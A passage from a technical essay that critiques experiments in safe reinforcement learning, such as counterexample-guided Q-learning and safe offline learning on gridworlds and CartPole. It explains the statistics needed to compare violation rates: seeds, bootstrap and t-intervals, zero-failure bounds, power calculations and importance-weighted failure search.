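It may even give that period extra weight. The curves plot the *accumulated* safety rate, which is the share of safe episodes so far, and Ji and Filieri don't explain how they got from a curve to the single figure in the table. In an appendix they refer to the "average accumulated safety rate". If that means the average height of the curve, each early accident counts again at every later point. Take an agent that fails in all of its first 1,000 episodes and in none of the next 4,000. Its safety rate is 0.80, but the average height of its curve is

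$$\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{n=1001}^{5000}\left(1-\frac{1000}{n}\right) \approx 0.48$$

The recalculated 28.7% is a reduction in the violation rate only if the table reports the share of safe episodes. If the table reports the average height of a curve, neither 28.7% nor 40.3% measures the reduction in violations, and calculating it would require the raw counts.

Ji and Filieri also incorrectly write that the number of failures is inversely proportional to the area under the safety curve. If a curve shows the current safety rate, the number of failures is the number of episodes minus the area. Raising the average height from 0.299 to 0.572 would then cut failures by 39%, compared with 48% under inverse proportionality.

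The table also shows an average reward higher than the safety rate in all ten pairs of figures, which is impossible if both cover the same episodes. An episode that ends in an unsafe state can't go on to reach the goal, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the average reward can't exceed the share of safe episodes. Plain Q-learning on DiscreteGrid, for example, has a safety rate of 0.299 and a reward of 0.924. The two columns most likely cover different periods, with the reward coming from late in training.

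If so, plain Q-learning was reaching both goals on DiscreteGrid in about 92% of late episodes. At most 8% can have ended in an accident, so it too would have met the 20% limit by then. Counterexample guidance would help on that task mainly by reducing accidents during learning. On MarsRover the late violation rate was at most 5.3% for the DQN and at most 14% for the guided agent, so the table doesn't establish that the guided agent's finished policy is any safer.

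### What the baselines were missing

The guided agent receives a penalty for unsafe states during practice, but Ji and Filieri never state whether the baselines received one online. On FrozenLake they probably didn't, since *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes the reward in the smaller 4 × 4 version as 1 for reaching the goal, with no penalty for falling into a hole.

An unpenalised agent still loses its chance to reach the goal when it has an accident, but that may not be enough to keep it safe with the discount factor of 0.9 used on all four tasks. A route seven moves shorter is worth about twice as much to the agent, since $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. If reward comes only from the goal, the agent would take the shorter route even at a 50% risk of an accident.

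QL-LCRL's reward discourages unsafe states, which makes it a more informative baseline than plain Q-learning. The difference from QL-LCRL is also smaller. On FrozenLake8x8, the violation rate was 7.0% lower than with QL-LCRL and 15.7% lower than with plain Q-learning.

The baselines also had no offline practice. An offline phase used an average of 6 to 21 counterexamples, depending on the task, with 50 or 100 simulated episodes for each, or about 300 extra episodes per phase on DiscreteGrid and 1,100 on FrozenLake8x8. These episodes added no accidents and took little computing time, since finding a counterexample on a laptop took an average of 0.08 seconds on DiscreteGrid and 3.87 seconds on MarsRover. But a Q-learner could also learn from its own recorded accidents without generating counterexamples, by replaying them with the same penalty and the same number of updates. Ji and Filieri didn't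 include such a learner, so we don't know how much the counterexamples contribute beyond replay.

In the sensitivity tests on FrozenLake8x8, the size of the penalty hardly affected the safety rate, which was 44.3% with a penalty of 0.1 and 43.6% with a penalty of 1, averaged over three amounts of practice. Five times as much practice on each counterexample raised the rate only from 43.3% to 45.0%, which is some evidence against the idea that the gain comes simply from the number of updates.

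The threshold for starting practice seems to have mattered more. When the program waited for odds of 10 to 1 before interrupting online learning, the safety rate was between 36.8% and 39.6%, above plain Q-learning's 33.9% but below QL-LCRL's 40.1%. So offline practice probably causes the improvement, but whether the method beats QL-LCRL on this task depends on that threshold.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* describes a related method that uses counterexamples as direct corrections. When the policy fails, a verification tool serves as the expert, and the neural network is adjusted towards its output. The abstract reports up to 70% fewer training episodes on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but gives no figure for violations. Fewer episodes don't necessarily mean fewer violations. If the episodes saved are mostly late ones, in which an ordinary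 learner would already have been safe, training could be 70% shorter with just as many violations.

### Giving Q-learning the same safe data

Lim and colleagues set up their comparison differently, using a separate *behaviour policy* to collect all the data so that the agent never visits an unsafe state in training. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must stay safe and vary its actions. It may be written by hand or trained on safe recordings. The baselines learn from the same policy, which answers the objection that the safe method simply had more information.

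What differs is the learning rule. With data from a cautious policy, the highest estimate in Q-learning's target may belong to an action nobody has tried. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with a weighted average of a kind:

$$y = r + \gamma\lambda \ln \sum_{a'} \tilde{\pi}_b(a'\mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

Here $\tilde{\pi}_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added for every action. A large $\lambda$ (not the Lagrangian coefficient) keeps the agent close to the behaviour policy, and as $\lambda$ decreases, the rule approaches the ordinary maximum.

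On a 4 × 4 FrozenLake, both the new method and Q-learning eventually outperformed the behaviour policy. The new method learned faster and varied less across its five seeds. However, this task is easy for methods trained only on safe data. The value of stepping into a hole stays at its initial zero, which is the lowest possible value because the only reward is positive. Both methods can therefore learn to avoid holes without ever falling into one.

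An untried step may look like the best one available when every move loses a point, as on Sutton and Barto's cliff. Suppose the safe action has a value of −5, the untried one still has a value of 0, and $\tilde{\pi}_b$ gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Lim and colleagues' final policy weights each action by $\tilde{\pi}_b\, e^{Q/\lambda}$, so the agent takes the untried action 60% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1 and 2.7% if it is 5. The protection against untried actions therefore depends on matching $\lambda$ to the size of the rewards.

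Lim and colleagues' other task is CartPole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart leaves its track. They count a tilt of more than 9° as unsafe. Their behaviour policies imitate a conventional controller, and the baselines are DQN and several methods designed to learn from fixed data.

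Most baselines failed or were unstable when the only actions were left and right, while the new method reached the best possible return. But the new method did poorly too when forces were continuous and the behaviour policy was trained on recordings. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect copy of the controller.

An ordinary DQN that overestimates an action will take it and correct the estimate from the result. Equalising the data prevented this, because the DQN here could learn only from actions the behaviour policy took. The experiment is a fair test of learning rules, but DQN's failure isn't evidence about unrestricted exploration, and the experiment doesn't measure how many accidents the safe method prevents compared with a DQN that explores for itself.

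### Comparing safety at equal return

Lim and colleagues compared policies with similar returns so that idle agents would not look safe. They recorded each learner's return and largest pole angle every 100 episodes, sorted the results into bins by return, and averaged the angles within each bin. The new method had smaller average angles than the baselines in most bins. It also had a lower share of episodes with angles above 9° in most bins.

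CQL, one of the baselines, kept the pole at small angles in several settings but performed badly, so an overall average of angles would have made it look better than it was. Within a bin, it is compared only with policies that performed equally well. On the nine-square grid, the robot that pushes against the wall would be compared only with other robots that earn −30.

Sorting by return creates a different problem on CartPole, because the return is the number of steps before the episode ended. An episode with a return below 500 ended because either the pole passed 12° or the cart left the track, so comparisons below 500 are mostly between these two kinds of failure. A small largest angle in a low-return bin means that the cart left the track, which counts as safe only because Lim and colleagues defined danger by the angle.

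The angle becomes meaningful in the top bin, at 500, because every episode there lasted to the end and the angle shows how much room the agent had left before failing. Lim and colleagues report that their method had the smallest angles in this bin in every setting, which is their best evidence for safer behaviour.

Luck can distort the result even there. If one learner balances the pole every time and another manages it once in ten tries, the top bin will include the second learner's successes but none of its failures. The nine-square grid is an extreme case, because a robot on the short route earns 6 when it doesn't slip and −3 when it does. Sorting single episodes by return would put all its falls in one bin and make the route look perfectly safe in the other. Sorting by a policy's average return over many test episodes avoids this. Reporting how many results each method has in each bin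 would also help, since a bin may mix a poor learner's best results with a good learner's routine ones.

On DiscreteGrid, QL-LCRL and counterexample guidance both ended with a reward of 0.99, but the violation rate over training was 61.3% for QL-LCRL and 42.8% for counterexample guidance. This is the most convincing comparison in Ji and Filieri's table, because the baseline had an incentive to avoid danger and the guided agent matched its final reward with a lower violation rate. However, the comparison covers only one task, and that task's square layout suits a method that describes danger with boxes.

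## How many runs and failures does a trustworthy comparison need?

Chance can distort a comparison between a safe learner and an unrestricted one in two ways. The same program can produce a safer or more dangerous policy each time it trains, and a dangerous policy can get through a test without failing. Longer tests reduce only the second problem, so the comparison also needs more training runs to reduce the first.

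Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the training runs of one algorithm to laboratory rats of one breed, which differ from birth and then have different experiences in the maze (*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*). Similarly, each run starts with random neural network weights, and what the agent learns next depends on its random actions and on random events in its environment. Researchers count training runs in *seeds*, named after the number that starts the random-number generator for each run.

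### Thousands of episodes from three seeds

Suppose a learner on the nine-square grid settles on the short route in half of its training runs and on the long route in the other half. Policies that take the short route fall in 10% of episodes and those that take the long route never fall, so the average over many runs is 5%. If researchers train three seeds and test each policy for 1,000 episodes, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three policies take the long route and the researchers see no falls in 3,000 episodes.

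With $S$ seeds and $m$ test episodes per seed, the variance of the measured failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{S\,m}$$

where $p$ is a policy's true failure rate, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of $p$ between training runs, and the bar means an average over runs. Testing for longer shrinks only the term that contains $m$. For the grid learner, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is 2.9 percentage points. Anyone who treated the 3,000 episodes as independent would calculate 0.4 points. The experiment is only as precise as one with about 56 independent episodes, and even endless testing of the same three policies would hardly improve it. Thirty seeds with 100 episodes each would bring the standard error down to 1.0 points with the same amount of testing, but with ten times as much training.

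Yun and colleagues report results that show this happening. On the lane task, SAC-Lagrangian was safe in 30.0% of the 10,000 test episodes from its ten seeds. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 29.1% to 30.9%. But when they summarised safety seed by seed, the interval ran from 0% to 66.7%, around an *interquartile mean* of 16.7%. (An interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.)

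Both averages would result if three of the ten policies were safe in every episode and the other seven were safe in none. Pooling all the episodes gives 30%. Dropping the two safest and two least safe runs leaves one safe policy among six, or 16.7%. If that is what happened, the 10,000 episodes provide only as much information as ten yes-or-no observations.

The *bootstrap* can calculate an interval that accounts for this. With ten seeds, a program draws ten seeds at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the episodes of each seed together. It calculates the average, repeats the draw thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing individual episodes instead would make the interval too narrow again.

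The total number of violations during a training run also counts as one observation, however many episodes the run took, because those episodes come from a single sequence of related policies.

The bootstrap works badly with three seeds. One in 27 resamples repeats the worst seed three times, and another one in 27 repeats the best. Each is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts from each end, so the interval runs from the worst seed to the best. If results are symmetric around the true average, all three seeds fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

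Student's t-interval allows more for small samples. It is $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $n$ seeds and $s$ is their standard deviation. For a 95% interval, Patterson and colleagues give $t$ as 4.303 with three seeds and 2.262 with ten. If the standard deviation is the same, the interval from three seeds is about 3.5 times as wide as the interval from ten. The t-interval assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, which is clearly wrong when each policy is either always safe or never safe.

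### No failures

A policy with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent episodes without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent has no failures in 1,000 episodes, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. With no failures in 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.03%. To support a claim of less than one failure per million episodes, researchers would need about three million episodes without a failure.

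This bound applies to one fixed policy. In the unlucky grid experiment, which had no falls in 3,000 episodes, the bound would be 0.1%, although the learner's policies fall in 5% of episodes on average. For a claim about the learner, $n$ has to be the number of seeds. PS2-RL and the heavily penalised SAC baseline were both safe with all ten seeds on the lane task. With $n = 10$, the bound is 26%, so on this evidence alone up to about a quarter of either method's training runs could end in a policy that fails the same test. Unlike the penalised baseline, PS2-RL also has a proof of safety that holds under its assumptions.

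Using more seeds narrows the uncertainty about how often a method succeeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds for each variant of its method. When all 50 reach a certain phase of the task in most test episodes, the paper's Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed would do the same is 92.9% to 100%. The Wilson interval still has a sensible width when every run succeeds or every run fails.

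On PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's training runs performed very badly. An experiment with ten seeds has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of including none of these runs, which would make DQN look better and more consistent than it is. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate average. Researchers would need 59 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run.

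### Comparing two low failure rates

Suppose one policy fails five times in 1,000 episodes and another fails nine times. The first seems almost twice as safe. But if the two policies were equally dangerous, each of the 14 failures would be about equally likely to come from either. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to nine is then the chance that 14 coin tosses give five or fewer heads, or nine or more:

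$$2 \times \frac{1+14+91+364+1001+2002}{2^{14}} \approx 0.42$$

This is the two-sided p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no true difference. A split of three to eleven still gives 0.06. The p-value doesn't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 until the split reaches two to twelve.

The number of episodes needed to tell two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart is approximately

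$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

for each policy. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, the bracket is 0.014875 and the denominator is 0.000025, so $n$ is about 4,700. For 0.05% and 0.1%, which are also a factor of two apart, it is about 47,000. What matters is mostly the number of failures, and in both cases researchers would expect about 70 in total.

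### How many seeds?

The same reasoning gives the number of seeds per method for a difference $\Delta$ between averages, if results vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), which draws lessons from refining trained models with reinforcement learning, applies this calculation to a measured standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), an earlier guide to choosing the number of seeds, warns that a test's stated error rates can be wrong when results don't meet its assumptions.

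Comparisons of reward and of violations can need very different numbers of seeds. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone simulation, the best filtered agent earned 3.8 points more than the best penalised baseline, with a spread of about 14 points. If that spread is the standard deviation between seeds, establishing the gain in reward would take more than 200 seeds per method, and the study used five. The difference in violations was far clearer. If all five filtered runs had fewer violations than all five baseline runs, a test based only on the order of the results would give a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008.

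With three seeds per method, a two-sided permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest results in one group, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four seeds per method, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

### From three seeds to ten

Three seeds are nevertheless common. Ray and colleagues used three for each algorithm in each Safety Gym environment. Their overall results average over 54 runs per algorithm, so they are steadier than the result for any single environment. Eckel and colleagues also averaged over three seeds when they tested their measure of consecutive unsafe steps, and ran 100 episodes after training.

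Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how misleading small samples can be. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the kind of result that papers publish would vary. Many published scores were far too high or too low, and one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. They argued that papers should report intervals instead of single numbers, so that readers can judge whether repeating the experiment would lead to the same conclusion. Their method for computing intervals resamples runs separately within each game and then combines the games. Even with all 26 games, the intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with ten.

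Agarwal and colleagues advise against replacing the interval with a yes-or-no significance test. A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. For the same reason, overlapping intervals for the two methods can't support the common claim that a safe method has fewer violations "at comparable reward". An interval for the difference in reward can support this claim if it excludes every loss that would matter in practice.

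CRAX is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could measure the effect of additional seeds. They ran every baseline with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level. With reward and cost combined, half the width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the average result with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They judged that later gains were small and chose ten seeds for their main results.

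Ten seeds is a sensible compromise for a benchmark with hundreds of runs, but the gains from additional seeds aren't negligible. With the same spread between seeds, a t-interval from ten seeds is about 42% narrower than one from five. Some tasks also need more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, where some runs never learn a useful policy. If two methods with similar averages each have a half-width of 30%, the half-width for their difference is about 42%, so only very large differences are clear on these three tasks.

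An interval can be narrow by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Researchers who stop adding seeds as soon as the interval looks narrow will tend to stop when this happens, so they should choose the number of seeds beforehand.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that most researchers have the computing resources to run enough seeds. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the results as the true values. They drew samples of different sizes and checked how often bootstrap intervals missed those values. With all tasks weighted equally, they concluded that reliable intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. At 100 seeds, the intervals were still about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly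 runs from 0 to 1. They estimate that papers with one to five seeds would need at least 20 to 50 times as much computation.

That requirement is high partly because the intervals for all eight algorithms must be right at once. Comparing two methods with very different violation rates takes far less data. Jordan and colleagues recommend adding controlled experiments to benchmarks to learn why a method works. Yun and colleagues ran one such experiment by testing without the safety layer.

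### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean because a few extreme results can't dominate it, so it needs fewer runs than the alternatives. When measuring safety, though, leaving out extreme results can hide the failures researchers need to know about. If two policies out of ten crashed in every episode and the other eight never crashed, the interquartile mean of the crash-free episode rate would be 100%.

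Patterson and colleagues argue against using interquartile means within a single task, because dropping the failed runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. In their cliff-walking example, a small share of DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. They accept interquartile means for averaging over many games, some of which are trivial and others nearly impossible.

Yun and colleagues reduce the problem by reporting three safety measures: the interquartile mean over seeds, the share of safe episodes over all seeds, and the largest violation. On the drone task, CPO had an interquartile mean of 83.3% but was safe in only 70.0% of all episodes. The largest violation shows how bad a failure can get, but it can only grow with more testing, so a fair comparison requires the same number of test episodes for each method.

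Another option from Patterson and colleagues is a *tolerance interval*, which covers a stated share of individual runs. As researchers add seeds, an interval for the average narrows towards a single point, while a tolerance interval settles at the actual spread between runs. The simplest one-sided form needs 29 seeds to give 95% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will do no worse than the worst of the 29, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

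### Resampling reward and violations together

On the grid, the seeds that earn 5.1 are the same ones that fall in 10% of episodes, and no policy earns 5.1 without ever falling. A reader who sees only separate intervals, 4 to 5.1 for reward and 0% to 10% for falls, could wrongly conclude that one does.

The correlation also affects any score that combines the two. If $R$ is a seed's reward, $V$ its violation rate and $w$ the weight on violations, then

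$$\text{Var}(R - wV) = \text{Var}(R) + w^2\,\text{Var}(V) - 2w\,\text{Cov}(R,V)$$

With $w = 11$, both routes score exactly 4, so the score has no uncertainty. Ignoring the last term would give a standard deviation of 0.78 per seed. When badly trained agents both earn less and fail more, ignoring that term underestimates the standard deviation instead. If reward and failures varied just as much between seeds but had a perfect negative correlation, the true standard deviation would be 1.1.

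A program can keep the correlation by drawing seeds as before and taking each seed's reward and violation rate together. Each draw gives a pair of averages, and plotting the pairs shows which combinations are plausible. To assess the claim that a safe method has fewer violations and loses no more than 5% of reward, the program calculates the share of draws in which both are true. Two separate 95% intervals guarantee only a 90% chance that both contain the true values, but using 97.5% intervals raises that guarantee to 95%.

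If two methods share their seeds, each draw should keep the matching runs together as well. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, each numbered seed starts every variant from the same state of the random-number generator, and the comparison uses the 50 differences between matching runs. Pairing runs this way removes some luck from the comparison if matching runs face similar conditions, such as the same layouts. The benefit may be small, because the agents soon act differently and so have different experiences.

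Selecting a checkpoint by one measure also biases the other. Suppose a robot on the grid takes the short route at all of 20 checkpoints, and researchers test each checkpoint for ten episodes. About 35% of these tests will have no falls and an average reward of 6. Researchers who pick the checkpoint with the highest reward will almost certainly report a reward of 6 and no falls, when the true figures are a reward of 5.1 and falls in 10% of episodes, because the same lucky episodes distort both measures. If the robot instead switches between the two routes during training, researchers who run long tests will pick a checkpoint that takes the short route if they select by reward, and one that takes the long route if they select by falls. Schmidt and colleagues selected by both measures when they chose the SafeDQN checkpoint with the highest return among the safest ones.

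Scoring runs by their maximum can change a result by more than the difference under study. Agarwal and colleagues rescored an Atari algorithm called DER by a rule based on the maximum score, as the paper on a rival, CURL, had done. DER's scores rose far above those reported for CURL, although CURL had seemed better. Averaging over the last several checkpoints avoids selecting the highest score. Averaging matters most for DQN, whose return in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* typically varied by 5 to 21 points between late checkpoints of the same run, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method.

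### Searching for failures

When failures are very rare, random testing may never find one. Uesato and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for starting situations in which an agent was likely to fail. Because a good agent fails too rarely to provide much training data, they trained a predictor on the failures of weaker but related agents and used it to choose which situations to test.

Such a search is good for finding faults, but the share of its tests that end in failure does not measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use. Suppose one starting situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a policy fails in half of the dangerous ones. Its failure rate in ordinary use is 0.005%, and a random test of 10,000 episodes has a 61% chance of finding no failures. A search that tries 100 dangerous situations will find about 50 failures, and reporting that 50% as the failure rate would overstate it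 by a factor of 10,000.

Researchers can recover the rate if they know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use, $p(x)$, and how often the search chooses it, $q(x)$. They weight each failure by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in test } i]$$

In the example, the search picks each dangerous situation 10,000 times as often as it would normally occur, so each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000 and the estimate is 0.005%. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate failure rates with far fewer tests. The weighting works only if the search has some chance of choosing every situation in which the agent could fail. Otherwise the estimate leaves out the failures the search cannot reach.

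Comparing two methods by searching for failures can also be unfair if the search suits one method better than the other. A predictor trained on early versions of a DQN may find the DQN's faults but miss many of a shielded agent's. The shielded agent would then seem safer even if both fail equally often. Training a separate predictor for each method, with the same number of tests, would make the comparison fairer.
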